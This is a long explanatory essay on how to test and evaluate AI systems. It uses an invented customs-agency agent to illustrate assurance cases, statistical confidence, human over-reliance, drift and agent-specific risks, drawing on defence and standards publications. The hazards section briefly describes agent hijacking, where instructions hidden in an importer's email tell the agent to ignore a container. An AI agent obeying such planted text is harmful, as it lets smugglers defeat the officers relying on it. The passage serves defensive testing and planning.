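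### Intended use and operating conditions

Suppose a customs agency wants to use an AI agent, a program built around a language model that can take actions as well as write text. (The agency and all its figures are invented.) A vendor has built one that reads shipping papers and importers' email, flags suspicious shipments and files inspection requests, each of which sends an officer to open a container. The agency's directors have told the vendor that the agent must find at least 90% of prohibited shipments, and have hired a security firm to check.

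The 90% target leaves a lot undefined. The directors and the testers have to agree whether "prohibited" covers undeclared fruit as well as guns, and which ports and kinds of freight count. They also have to agree what "find" means, because an agent could note a concern about a container that still leaves the port unopened. After a week of argument, they agree that for sea freight at the agency's two ports, with papers in English, Spanish or Chinese, the agent must file an inspection request for at least 90% of shipments containing weapons or drugs before they leave the port. The agent must hand anything outside those conditions to an officer, and the testers also have to check that it does.

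The Department of Defense treats the use of AI as a design choice that does not belong in a requirement. The customs directors followed this advice and described the job without specifying the technology, so they can still discover that a list of simple rules does it just as well. The guidebook also warns against requirements such as "detects targets as well as humans", because people vary and it is unclear whether the system has to match the best officer or the average one, on a good day or a typical one. If the directors insist on a comparison, the testers can give the officers and the agent the same shipments. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends paired comparisons of this kind, because a hard item is hard for both sides and much of the noise cancels out.

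### What could go wrong

Military safety engineers use "hazard" for a condition that can lead to harm, and "risk" for a combination of how bad the harm would be and how likely it is. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, brought this vocabulary to AI on behalf of the Pentagon's AI office. Charnetzki and Pomales (2025), in *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems*, who work at MITRE, applied hazard analysis to language models that look up documents before they answer. The customs agent is similar, since it acts on papers and email that strangers wrote. Its testers list five hazards:

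- Smugglers write false papers and change their methods after a seizure.
- Somebody hides instructions in an email that tell the agent to ignore a container, which is a form of agent hijacking.
- A scan is blurred, or an importer uses trade slang that the model has rarely met.
- The agent files a request against the wrong container, so the officers open a box of shoes.
- The officers get so many false alarms that they stop reading the requests carefully.

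Only the first two involve an opponent, which affects the choice of test. Testers can estimate how often blurred scans cause mistakes by sampling scans. They cannot sample a smuggler's choices the same way, because smugglers look for whatever works and then repeat it. Testing against smugglers requires red teaming, which has its own way of counting failures.

### Claims and the assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim to its evidence. For every system, Kapusta and colleagues start with the same broad claim that, throughout its life and within its defined scope, it will achieve its intended outcomes "without introducing unacceptable risks". The word "unacceptable" is needed because no system is free of risk. Developers split this claim into smaller ones until each can be settled by a test, an inspection or some other evidence.

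The work has three phases. First, the developers describe the mission and the system, write the claims, and decide what evidence each claim needs and who has the authority to accept it. Writing the claims early makes it harder to narrow them later to fit the results. The developers then test the system, fix the problems they find, and retest until those people accept the top claim. After the system enters service, they monitor it and reassess it at regular intervals and after major changes.

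The team wants a single argument because separate reviews can each pass a system and still miss a serious weakness. In their example, one group tests a robot's software for familiar security holes, and a safety board checks that its mechanical parts are reliable. Neither group asks whether an attacker could feed the robot's sensors a misleading input that makes it move dangerously, so both report favourably on an unsafe robot.

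Kapusta's team leaves templates and examples for future work, so the table below applies the method to the customs agent. The figures are illustrative.

| Smaller claim | Planned evidence | Does the evidence reach the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent finds at least 90% of prohibited shipments at both ports | Score on 400 prohibited test shipments | Only for the larger port, which supplied all 400 |
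| It flags no more than 2% of lawful shipments | Score on 5,000 lawful shipments | Yes, if officers have checked that they were lawful |
| It files requests against the right container | 300 trial filings in a copy of the inspection system | Yes, down to an error rate of about 1% |
| Nobody outside the agency can steer it through papers or email | None | No |
| Officers act sensibly on its requests | Trial with working officers | Not until the trial |

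The fourth row is the customs equivalent of the robot example. The security firm's draft contract covers the agency's network and logins, and the people measuring the agent's score use honest documents, so nobody is assigned to send it a dishonest email. The empty cell shows this gap while a test is still easy to add.

The gap in the first row is harder to see because the evidence looks relevant. To find it, the testers ask what else would have to be true for 400 shipments to prove the claim. One answer is that smuggling at the smaller port resembles smuggling at the larger one. They write that down as a separate claim and find no evidence for it. The agency can collect test shipments from the smaller port or, until it has them, narrow the claim and use the agent only at the larger port.

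An assurance case exposes gaps only in claims that somebody wrote down. If no one had thought of hidden instructions, the fourth row would not exist and the table would look better, which is a good reason to have professional attackers of AI systems review the list of hazards first. The framework also lets each programme decide how much risk is acceptable. That is sensible because it covers both translation software and weapons, but a programme that sets a lax threshold could produce a sound-looking case for a poor system.

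### Measures and thresholds

Testing a claim requires a measure, and a badly chosen one can do harm. The Department of Defense guidebook describes a hypothetical detector for chemical attacks. If the contract rewards the developer only for catching attacks, training will push the detector to sound the alarm at everything, until soldiers cannot use it. The guidebook also mentions a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack, which would be useless even though it would be right 99.99999% of the time.

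Customs has the same problem because contraband is rare. If 200 of every 100,000 shipments were prohibited, an agent that never flagged anything would be 99.8% accurate. The testers therefore use recall, the share of prohibited shipments that the agent flags, and the false-alarm rate, the share of lawful shipments that it flags by mistake. Analysts sometimes combine recall and precision (the share of flags that are right) into the F1 score, which weights them equally. The directors consider missing a crate of rifles worse than opening a crate of shoes, so they keep the measures separate.

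The limit on false alarms depends on how many containers the officers can open, which is 2,200 a month. If the agent finds 180 of the 200 prohibited shipments, it can raise about 2,020 false alarms, or 2% of the 99,800 lawful shipments. At that rate about one request in 12 turns up contraband, which is about 40 times better than opening containers at random. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the agent would file nearly 5,000 mistaken requests, more than twice what the officers can handle, and many of the prohibited shipments it flagged would go unopened.

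In this illustration, the 90% target reflects a judgement that the agency can tolerate 20 missed shipments a month. Testers can explain how many more false alarms a higher target would cause, but the directors have to choose the target, and they should do so before anyone sees a score. The British framework *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* includes performance targets among the documents to produce at the planning stage, so that later tests can measure the system against them.

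### Test data

The testers now need prohibited shipments whose contents they know. The agency's file of past seizures supplies some, but it includes only shipments that officers caught. An agent could score 95% on those and still miss every shipment that uses a smuggling method officers have never detected. The testers therefore mix in made-up shipments, with papers that experienced officers write from intelligence about methods they suspect.

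Made-up cases can also mislead testers, because AI models pick up patterns that people do not notice. An agent might catch the officers' inventions because of some quirk in how the officers write. The Department of Defense recommends checking statistically that synthetic data resemble real data, and watching for a gap between a model's results on the two. It also distinguishes verification from validation. Verification means checking that data are correct, correctly labelled, sufficient and free of tampering. Validation means checking that they suit the mission, which includes covering the situations the system will meet. The seizure file could pass verification but fail validation.

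The shipments labeled lawful need checking too, because officers never opened most of them and some may contain contraband. If the agent flagged one of those, the test would wrongly count it as a false alarm. Opening a random sample of the containers would help the testers estimate how many of these labels are wrong.

Developers commonly set aside 10% to 30% of their data for testing, and the guidebook describes reserving part of it for outside testers only. The customs testers keep their shipments away from the vendor altogether.

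### What the testers can see

Testers can work with three levels of access, and the claims they want to settle determine which they need.

| Level of access | What the testers can do | What they could learn about the customs agent |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Send papers and email, and record what the agent flags and files | Whether it finds 90% of the test shipments |
| Internals | Read its instructions, logs and training data, or examine the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) | Why it missed a shipment, and whether it had seen the test shipments before |
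| Safeguards removed | Run it without protections such as the filter that screens incoming email | What happens when an attack gets past the filter |

Testers can check the 90% claim from outputs alone. Internals help when they have to generalise from a few failures. If the logs show that the agent missed seven shipments because it skipped every second page of a long document, the testers know what to try next and the vendor knows what to fix. Running the agent without its filter helps test the claim about hidden instructions. If the filtered agent resists every attack and the unfiltered one obeys them all, the agency's safety depends on the filter alone.

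A customs agency will rarely have full access to the agent it is testing. The vendor can hand over its own instructions and logs, but it built the agent on another company's model and may not have that model's weights or training data. The Department of Defense expects similar trouble with military equipment, where the government sometimes cannot even query the model separately from the rest of the system. It advises testing the whole system for failures common in machine learning, such as large changes in output after tiny changes in input, and using simulation to search for bad cases. It also suggests asking bidders for prices at several levels of access, while testers estimate how much time and money that access would save.

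Asking developers questions is easier than getting access to their systems. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) lists interview questions for developers, including how they chose their measures, how they tested whether the model generalises, and how well it works for different groups of people. If a vendor cannot answer a question, that suggests where testers should look.

Researchers at MITRE want to make this kind of inquiry systematic. Pomales and Charnetzki (2025), in *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, propose a trustworthiness metric for the Pentagon that comes from checklists about how a team designed and built a system. One checklist covers the detailed requirements that a programme office derives from its broad goals. Its 14 items include whether end users helped to write the requirements, whether the system will log its activity, and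 whether anyone has defined what happens outside the model's safe limits. The lead tester fills it in with the programme manager and technical experts. They can repeat this during development, but the last round has to come before they write the test strategy, because the answers change the tests:

- If the team has defined the hardware's limits, testers test up to those limits. If it hasn't, they push the hardware until it fails.
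- If the team has a documented procedure for replacing the model, an AI specialist reviews it. If not, testers ask the team to retrain and replace the model during live testing.

For the customs agent, the team might learn that nobody specified what the agent should do with a language it doesn't know. The testers would then add shipments with Turkish and Vietnamese papers to see whether the agent refers them to an officer or guesses.

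The checklist is a good way to decide where to spend testing time, and it could help agencies whose staff are new to AI, but it is weaker as a measure of trustworthiness. A vendor could tick all 14 boxes and still deliver an agent that finds 60% of prohibited shipments, because the boxes describe the work that went into the system. No published evidence yet shows that systems with better checklists perform better in service, and in September 2025 the MITRE team was still looking for partners for pilot projects. Until those pilots produce results, the agency should use the checklist to plan its tests, but not as evidence for the 90% claim.

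### How many shipments to test

Suppose the agent flags 93 of 100 prohibited test shipments, and the vendor announces that the agent has beaten the 90% target (all results in this part are illustrative). Another 100 shipments might have produced 88 or 96, and the agency cares about the thousands of shipments that nobody has tested.

Imagine that the agent's true rate is exactly 90%. Luck would still move its score on 100 shipments, typically by about 3 percentage points, which comes from the formula √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 100) = 0.03. A score of 93 is only one such step above 90, and luck produces steps of that size all the time. The statistician Edwin Wilson turned this reasoning into an interval. It contains every true rate that lies within 1.96 steps of the score, where the size of the step depends on the rate under consideration. With p for the score, n for the number of shipments and z = 1.96,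 the ends of the interval are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Over many tests, intervals made this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time. For a score of 93 out of 100, the interval runs from about 86% to 97%. This neither proves nor refutes the claim, because the true rate could plausibly be 87% or 95%. A score of 80 would refute it, because the interval would end at about 87%.

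With 400 shipments the step shrinks to 1.5 points. If the agent flags 372 of them, its score is again 93%, but the interval now runs from about 90.1% to 95.1%. The claim passes, though it would have failed with one more miss.

| Prohibited shipments found (illustrative) | Score | 95% Wilson interval | Claim of at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% | Refuted |
| 93 of 100 | 93% | 86% to 97% | Unproven |
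| 96 of 100 | 96% | 90.2% to 98.4% | Passes |
| 372 of 400 | 93% | 90.1% to 95.1% | Passes |

The lower end of the interval has to clear the threshold, so the burden of proof falls on the vendor. This is appropriate for contraband. For a tool that sorts the agency's mail, the directors might accept any result that doesn't rule out the tool meeting the threshold.

Before paying for a test, the agency should also work out how likely a good agent is to pass it. An agent with a true rate of 93% would pass the 100-shipment test only about one time in six, since it would need 96 or more. With 400 shipments, its chances are slightly better than even. Giving it about four chances in five takes roughly 720 shipments, while an agent with a true rate of 95% has the same chance with about 240. A vendor that expects a narrow pass therefore has reason to want a big test, and an agency that can afford only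 100 shipments will probably end up without an answer.

Lawful shipments are plentiful, so the false-alarm claim is easier to test. If the agent wrongly flags 75 of 5,000, the interval runs from about 1.2% to 1.9%, which is below the 2% limit.

A perfect record also leaves some doubt. Suppose the agent makes 300 trial filings, all against the right container. An agent with a true error rate of 1% would have about a 5% chance of doing this (0.99^300), so the testers can rule out error rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. Dividing 3 by the number of error-free trials gives this limit approximately. An agent that files 2,200 requests a month could therefore still send officers to the wrong container about 22 times a month. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 error-free trials.

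Official guidance is moving towards confidence intervals. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide that CAISI published in January 2026, asks evaluators to quantify uncertainty with confidence intervals or standard errors, according to ExecutiveGov. British practice is less consistent. The *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* describes evidence in the form "with X% confidence, performance >= threshold", but one of its sample results is an accuracy of 92% "exceeding the 90% target", with no number of test cases given. The lower end of a 95% Wilson interval around 92% is above 90% only with about 865 cases or more.

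### Stating the statistical model

This arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent, and in real test sets they often aren't. Suppose the 400 shipments come from 40 smuggling schemes with 10 shipments each. An agent that catches a scheme once will probably catch it again, so the tenth shipment adds less information than the first. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the size of each group and r measures how alike its members are. With m = 10 and a modest r of 0.1, the 400 shipments count as only about 210 independent ones. The interval widens to about 89% to 96%, so the agent that had just passed is unproven again.

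Running the same shipments several times causes a related problem. Testers have good reason to do it, because language models can answer the same question differently on different runs. But 100 shipments run four times each are still 100 shipments, even if the spreadsheet has 400 rows.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary of its February 2026 report NIST AI 800-3, recommends that evaluators openly state their statistical model and its assumptions, starting with which of two quantities they are estimating. Benchmark accuracy is how well a system does on the particular questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions from which the test was drawn. Running the customs agent 50 times on the same 100 shipments would give a very precise estimate of benchmark accuracy, but the customs agency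 wants to know generalized accuracy, and that estimate also depends on which 100 shipments were in the test. NIST found that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so an agency choosing between two vendors could easily pay extra for a difference that may not hold beyond the test questions.

NIST then recommends considering a generalized linear mixed model, a standard tool in other fields that AI evaluators rarely use. In its simplest form, the chance pᵢ that the agent finds shipment i follows

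log(pᵢ ÷ (1 − pᵢ)) = a + dᵢ

where a is the agent's general ability and dᵢ is how easy or hard that shipment is. The model treats the dᵢ as draws from a bell curve and estimates how widely they spread. With an illustrative a of 3, the agent finds a typical shipment 95% of the time. A hard one, with dᵢ at −2, gets through more than a quarter of the time.

NIST tried this on the results of 22 leading language models on three public benchmarks. Its estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the simple averages but had narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on more assumptions, some of which the evaluator can check against the data.

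The model also separates variation between questions from variation across repeated attempts at the same question. The language models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables of data and on judging whether logical arguments are valid. On the table problems, they tended to get a given question consistently right or wrong, with large differences between questions. On the logic problems, they wavered more on each question. If an agent checking customs shipments wavers, running it twice on each shipment may catch more. If it always misses the same kind of shipment, running it again wastes money, and a smuggler who finds the weakness can keep using it.

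NIST also found that the question writers' difficulty ratings were a poor guide to which questions were hard for the models. The customs testers should therefore be careful about letting officers decide which smuggling methods are "easy" and need only a few test cases.

Other researchers are trying to reduce the number of repeated runs needed. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026), a related model that gives each task its own success rate produced estimates from five runs per task that closely tracked the results of 80 runs. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) is a good example of disclosure. It explains that the analysis includes a term for each prompt because the same prompts were used repeatedly, and it lists which statistical tests were primary and which exploratory.

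The plan should name the statistical model in advance, as it does the threshold. Otherwise, an evaluator with a borderline result could try three reasonable methods and report the one that clears 90%. Even when the model is chosen honestly, generalized accuracy covers only shipments like those in the test, and next year's smugglers may do something new. Evaluators need results from working ports to assess that risk.

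### When to stop

Testing 400 shipments takes time, and somebody will want to look at the results early. Suppose the testers check after every 100 shipments and stop as soon as the whole interval is above 90%. Each check gives the agent another chance to pass by luck. An agent whose true rate is exactly 90% would pass a single check about 2.5% of the time, but with four checks its chance of passing rises to about 6%.

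The simplest rule is to fix the number of test cases in advance and ignore the score until the end. Medical researchers, who cannot always wait, set a stricter passing score for every check so that the overall risk of error stays the same. Under this approach, the customs agent would pass early if it got 98 of the first 100 shipments right, 191 of the first 200 or 283 of the first 300. Otherwise it would need 375 of 400 at the end, instead of 372. The testers should shuffle the shipments beforehand, or the early checks will mostly measure performance on whichever kind came first.

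Stopping early for failure is easier. Under the fixed plan the agent can miss at most 28 shipments and still pass, so the testers can stop at the 29th miss without any statistical penalty. They may continue anyway to learn what else it misses.

The claim about hidden instructions needs different rules because an attacker who fails can try again. A red team stops after an agreed number of attempts or hours, and the plan has to set that limit beforehand because finding no successful attacks in an afternoon is much weaker evidence than finding none in a month.

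## Testing how well the system works in use

Suppose the customs agent in the invented example passes its planned test by finding 372 of 400 prohibited shipments. The agency's directors still do not know whether the agent will work with the ports' computers, whether officers will act on its requests, or whether it will perform as well next year. Military buyers have the same worries, and in May 2024 the Pentagon's AI office released frameworks that address them in four stages (CDAO, 2024).

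Testers examine the model alone, then the model inside a system, then people working with the system. In the last stage, testers watch the system perform representative missions "in a realistic environment against realistic adversaries", according to CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024). The armed services also use an older division between developmental and operational testing. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), developmental testers in the Air Force check that equipment is safe to fly and meets contract requirements, while operational testers concentrate on tactics. AI has blurred this division because operational testers now examine the model as well.

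The rules for those operational testers are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). The table combines them with the four stages.

| Stage | What testers measure | What the contractor supplies | What government testers do themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Accuracy, precision and recall, including on odd or hostile inputs | The trained model, its training and validation data, and the settings used in training | Run the model on data the contractor has never seen |
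| Model inside the system | Whether the parts work together reliably and securely | Software emulations, descriptions of the interfaces, safety documents | Run the model on the planned hardware, or a simulation of it, with the other parts attached |
| People with the system | Whether users can predict it, understand it and catch its mistakes | Instructions and other help for users | Hold trials with operators |
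| Realistic operation | Whether the unit using it accomplishes the mission | Results of its own earlier tests | Plan and run the missions, reusing the contractor's results where they are relevant |

### The model alone

If the customs agent were a list of rules written by a programmer, ordinary software testing would be enough. The Department of Defense guidebook treats that older kind of AI as "just software". A model that learned from examples needs more care with data, so the guidebook separates the data into four sets. Developers train the model on the first and adjust its settings with the second. They share the third with the government so that both sides score the model in the same way. The government keeps the fourth to itself, and none of its items may appear in the other three.

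The fourth set has to include faulty inputs and cases unlike anything in the training data, and it should grow over time. A model often gives confident answers to cases unlike those it was trained on, with nothing in the answer to warn the user. An image classifier trained on summer photographs may label a snow-covered tank as a rock. Testers therefore want to know how different their test set is from the training set, and whether it contains the combinations of conditions the system will encounter in the field.

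Testers can use combinatorial testing, one of the techniques the manual lists, to cover every pair of conditions without testing every combination. Suppose the customs papers vary by cargo (four kinds), scan quality (three levels), language (three) and port (two). That makes 72 combinations, but 12 well-chosen shipments are enough to include every pair, such as a blurred scan with Chinese papers. This can reveal a blind spot with few tests. However, one shipment per pair is far too few to estimate how often the agent fails, and the method can miss a failure that needs three conditions at once.

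Training also involves chance, so two runs on identical data can produce different models. A contractor's good score therefore applies only to the model that was tested, and testers need to record which model they have.

### The model inside the system

Engineers often compress a model to fit the computer on a drone or vehicle, and the smaller version may behave differently. The manual tells testers to look for these differences. For systems with several models, the manual also asks testers to consider each model and then the combined result, because one model's mistake can become another's input.

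Some failures at this stage have little to do with AI. For example, the smaller port's inspection system might cut off comments after 200 characters, so the officer receives a request to open a container without the reason for it. The vendor could not have found this by testing the agent on the vendor's own computers. The think tank CNAS (2025) warned that technical measures of a module or system may not match how well it performs in operation, and recommended revising the measures as the military's ideas about the mission change.

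### Do people rely on it too much or too little?

The Pentagon uses the term "calibrated trust" to mean that people rely on a system about as much as it deserves. Officers fall short of this if they open exactly the containers the agent flags, which adds nothing to its judgment, or if they ignore its flags, which makes it useless.

Approval records alone cannot show whether an agency has achieved this. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, point out that approvals become more common both when a system improves and when approving becomes a habit. They want commands to record when operators reject a recommendation, and why. Testers can go further by giving operators cases that the testers already know the system gets wrong.

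The customs testers could ask 40 officers to review the same 60 shipment files and decide which containers to open. Half of the officers would see the agent's flags and half would not. The testers know that 20 of the shipments are prohibited, and chose them to include 15 that the agent flagged and five that it missed. The agent also wrongly flagged 10 of the 40 lawful shipments. These figures are illustrative.

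| Shipments | Decisions in each group | Opened by officers working alone | Opened by officers who saw the flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited, flagged | 300 | 60% | 85% |
| Prohibited, missed by the agent | 100 | 50% | 20% |
| Lawful, flagged by mistake | 200 | 20% | 45% |

The officers relied on the agent too little when they dismissed 15% of its correct flags. They relied on it too much when it did not flag a shipment, and the share they caught of the prohibited shipments it missed fell from 50% to 20%. If the agent flags 90% of prohibited shipments at the ports, the officers will open 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 79% of them. That is far more than the 59% they would open alone, but well short of 90%, even though the agent has met its target.

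Signal detection theory distinguishes officers' ability to recognize prohibited shipments from their willingness to open shipments in general. It measures that ability as d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of prohibited shipments opened, F is the share of lawful ones opened, and z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve. For flagged shipments, d′ was about 1.1 for officers working alone and 1.2 for those who saw the flags. The flags barely improved officers' ability to recognize contraband and mostly made them more willing to open shipments, whether prohibited or lawful.

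Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, found the same pattern at the Maryland Test Facility, which the contractor SAIC runs for the Department of Homeland Security. They asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some volunteers first saw a label stating that a person or a computer had judged the pair to match or not to match. The labels shifted the ratings by a full step on the scale but did not change how well the volunteers told the pairs apart. Whether the label credited a person or a computer made no difference, although the volunteers said they distrusted human judgments more. A questionnaire about trust would have predicted the wrong result, so testers should measure what people do.

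The customs trial would probably overstate how well the system works in use. In the trial, 15 of 25 flags are right, but at the ports only about one in 12 will be. Officers who keep opening boxes and finding only shoes are likely to start dismissing more requests. The 300 decisions also come from only 20 people, so they are not independent.

Testers also need to know how quickly people recover when a system fails. Richard and colleagues summarise decades of research, which found that more automation usually improves routine work and lowers the workload but leaves people slower to notice a failure and worse at taking over. A tester can measure this by making the system fail at a random moment and timing how long the operator takes to notice the failure and then to correct it. Explanations from the system do not reliably help, and sometimes make people rely on it even more.

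In 2023 the Pentagon opened the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation to turn such methods into standards. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to launch pilot focused on 'calibrated trust' in AI* described the plan that year, with the department's research office as sponsor and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute as coordinator. Carnegie Mellon's *SEI and DOD Center to Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems* acknowledged that no established standards existed for measuring calibrated trust. In August 2026 Richard and colleagues still called human supervision the largest gap in the evidence for military AI agents. Their review left out most research methods that use human subjects, so some of the missing measures may exist in research they did not cover.

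### Realistic operation

In the last stage, testers try to recreate the conditions of the real job, including tired operators, bad weather and an enemy. They also simulate events that are too rare or dangerous to stage. The manual requires testers to check how accurately the simulation represents both the system and its surroundings, because errors in the simulation would distort their assessment of the system.

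When a test is fully realistic, testers often don't know the right answers. At a real border crossing, nobody knows how many travellers got through on someone else's passport. A staged trial gives up some realism so that testers know the answers. Homeland Security's science directorate has used this method for years in its biometric technology rallies at the Maryland Test Facility. Companies bring their cameras and face-matching software, and volunteers whose identities the testers know walk up to the cameras as travellers would.

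The 2020 rally asked whether face recognition could cope with the masks that people wore during the pandemic. Over ten days, 582 volunteers from 60 countries helped to test 60 combinations of cameras and matching software. The testers recorded whether each combination identified people with and without masks, how long it took, and how satisfied the volunteers were. In January 2021 the directorate reported the following identification rates:

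| | Median combination | Best combination |
|---|---|---|
| Without masks | about 93% | about 100% |
| With masks | about 77% | about 96% |

Masks raised the median failure rate from about 7% to 23%, but had much less effect on the best combination of camera and software. An airport that bought a typical system because of the 96% headline figure would have seen more failures than it expected. The software has changed since 2020, so the numbers are of little use to a buyer now, but the test design is still good. It used the same people with and without masks, which isolates the effect of the mask, and it tested the camera and software together. This matters because a matching algorithm that does well on sharp photographs can still fail when the camera at the gate takes a blurred one.

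The volunteers were not rushing to catch flights and had no reason to hide their faces, so the rates apply only to cooperative travellers. A separate test with impostors would be needed to measure how the system performs with uncooperative ones.

### Drift and updates

A system can pass all four stages and then get worse without anyone changing it. Engineers call this drift, and it happens when the data reaching the system change, for example because shippers adopt a new form or smugglers switch methods. The model's training then fits the data less and less well. The National Academies committee explains that when a model in use stops performing as expected, its developers have to retrain it.

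That moment is hard to notice. The customs agent files about 2,200 requests a month. If it filed only 1,900 in a month with the usual traffic, chance would be an unlikely explanation, since it typically moves the figure by only about 46. But the drop could mean that smugglers had gone elsewhere, a form had changed, or the agent was missing more. Opening random containers would not settle which. If the agent misses 20 prohibited shipments a month among the roughly 97,800 it does not flag, officers would have to open about 4,900 containers on average to find one, which is more than two months' work.

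A cheaper method is to mix made-up paperwork for known contraband into the daily stream. If testers add 30 such cases a month, the agent should flag about 27. Flagging only 25 in a month would mean little, but flagging only 20 would be a reason to stop and investigate. The testers have to keep inventing new cases, or they will miss the smugglers' new methods for the same reason the agent does.

Under the Department of Defense manual, much of this work is planned before a system enters service. The programme manager must write down which changes will trigger a new test. Testers must support ways to detect drift promptly, raise an automatic alert, and return to an earlier version or a safer mode if the new one does not work as it should.

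Even updates meant to improve a system need their own test. Suppose the vendor moves the customs agent to a newer language model, and its score on the 400 shipments rises from 372 to 374. The testers compare the two versions shipment by shipment and find that the new one catches 14 that the old one missed, but misses 12 that the old one caught. If those 12 all had Spanish papers, the update has created a weakness that the total doesn't show. This comparison, called regression testing, is worth repeating after every change, including changes to the agent's instructions or the tools it can use. Testers need to redo nearly all their earlier tests for a new model, but not for a corrected spelling on the officers' screen.

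### What agents add

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which will use AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer commanders options. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing and oversight, but official methods for testing such systems are limited. The December 2024 manual, as issued, did not apply to generative AI, which produces text or images and is the basis of most current agents. The Department of Defense guidebook left the problems specific to generative AI to later editions.

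Richard and colleagues examined the assumptions behind existing methods. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 public documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen specialists. From these they identified eight assumptions in four groups, and argued that agents weaken all of them, as the customs agent illustrates.

| What testers usually assume | How an agent upsets it | At the customs agency |
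|---|---|---|
| They can define in advance what the system will read and do | The agent chooses its own sources and plans its own steps | It looks up an importer on a website that no tester considered |
| The system stays as it was tested until someone changes it | The agent remembers, and its memories affect later decisions | Fifty clean deliveries make it lenient about the fifty-first |
| Parts that work separately will work together | Agents pass each other free text, and each interprets it | One agent writes "probably fine" and the next reads it as "cleared" |
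| A person can supervise the system | Decisions arrive faster than anyone can check them | Officers approve requests in batches at the end of a shift |

The case in the second row undermines the normal routine for retesting. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent keeps the picture of ships at sea up to date across changes of watch. It passes on its own inferences along with the sensor detections, and the new officer cannot tell them apart. Nobody has installed an update, so no rule requires a retest, and the test evidence becomes outdated even though the records show no change to the system.

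Agents also make it harder to decide whether a result was right. In another scenario, an agent proposes two moves of military units. One transfers a maintenance unit between support areas. The other reassigns the unit that protects the main force, an hour before that force goes into action. A tester who sorted both under "unit reassignment" and checked only the first could approve the dangerous kind without seeing it. Testers also have to check the agent's steps as well as its final answer, because it can reach an acceptable answer by an unsafe route.

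The paper's first remedy is for testers to make smaller claims. They may be able to show that an agent is fit for one role in stated conditions even when they cannot show that it is fit for command in general. For the most serious actions, a separate program can check each proposed step against fixed rules and block those that break them. Testers can also run the same task many times, with the same memory at the start, to learn how much an agent normally varies and recognise changes beyond that range. Test evidence can also carry an expiry date and a named owner, much as a safety certificate does.

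One proposal would suit the customs agency well. The testers keep a frozen copy of the agent that passed, and every month they give it and the working agent the same sample of real shipments. If the two begin to disagree, the likely reason is the working agent's accumulated memory. The testers still have to find out which is right, since the working agent may have learned something useful from its memory.

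Richard and colleagues are persuasive about where current methods are weak, but they reason from how agents work and did no tests. They worked only from public documents and acknowledge that classified programmes may already have answers. Many of their remedies come from recent papers, and nobody has tried these remedies in a military command.

### Who is left to do the testing

This testing takes people with unusual skills. In 2023 the National Academies committee concluded that, among other shortcomings, the Air Force paid too little attention to how people and AI work together and had too few people trained to test AI. The committee urged the service to adopt a long-range strategy with measurable goals. It also recommended that the Secretary of the Air Force name a champion for AI testing, a general or senior civilian with experience in both AI and testing and the authority to make changes.

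Since then the Pentagon has produced much of the written guidance that testers lacked, including the four frameworks, the operational manual and the 2025 guidebook. It has also shrunk the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which wrote the manual. Congress created this office in 1983 after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which had jammed in Vietnam. The office oversees the armed services' tests and reports to both Congress and the Secretary of Defense.

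On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing-oversight office cut to 30 civilians and 15 service members. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) compared the new total of 45 with the 94 people then working there, 82 of them civilians, according to DefenseScoop. Congress's auditors instead counted authorised civilian posts, including empty ones, which fell from 126 to 30.

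Hegseth argued that the office duplicated other work and slowed the delivery of weapons, and that cutting its staff would save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025). The military services still do their own testing, and former officials told Defense One that safety might not suffer, though the office's second opinions might get worse. Those opinions are most useful when the service running the test badly wants the weapon.

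The auditors' evidence supports the worry about second opinions. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had taken on more programmes than they could handle, some in fields they did not know. The staff told the auditors that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. Their office had just lost most of its posts, so they may not be impartial, and the audit did not identify a case of this happening. The loss of data is easier to verify. The order ended support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which managed the raw test data, so staff lost access to the data for about two months.

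The office's oversight list also shrank from 265 programmes to 173, according to an August 2026 letter to Hegseth from members of Congress, which Senator Warren's office (2026) released. In February 2026 the list included only 15 of about 110 projects on one of the Pentagon's fast routes for buying weapons, and staff fear that the services could use that route to avoid operational tests. AI-enabled systems that change every few months are natural candidates for a fast route, so the systems that most need repeated testing may be among the least likely to get an outside check. By the end of July the office's unclassified annual reports had also disappeared from its website.

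## Testing how the system stands up to attack

The customs agent in the invented example has passed its accuracy test, so the directors turn to the empty row in its assurance case and widen the security firm's contract to cover attacks through papers and email. The firm's staff will look for the worst messages a clever smuggler could send.

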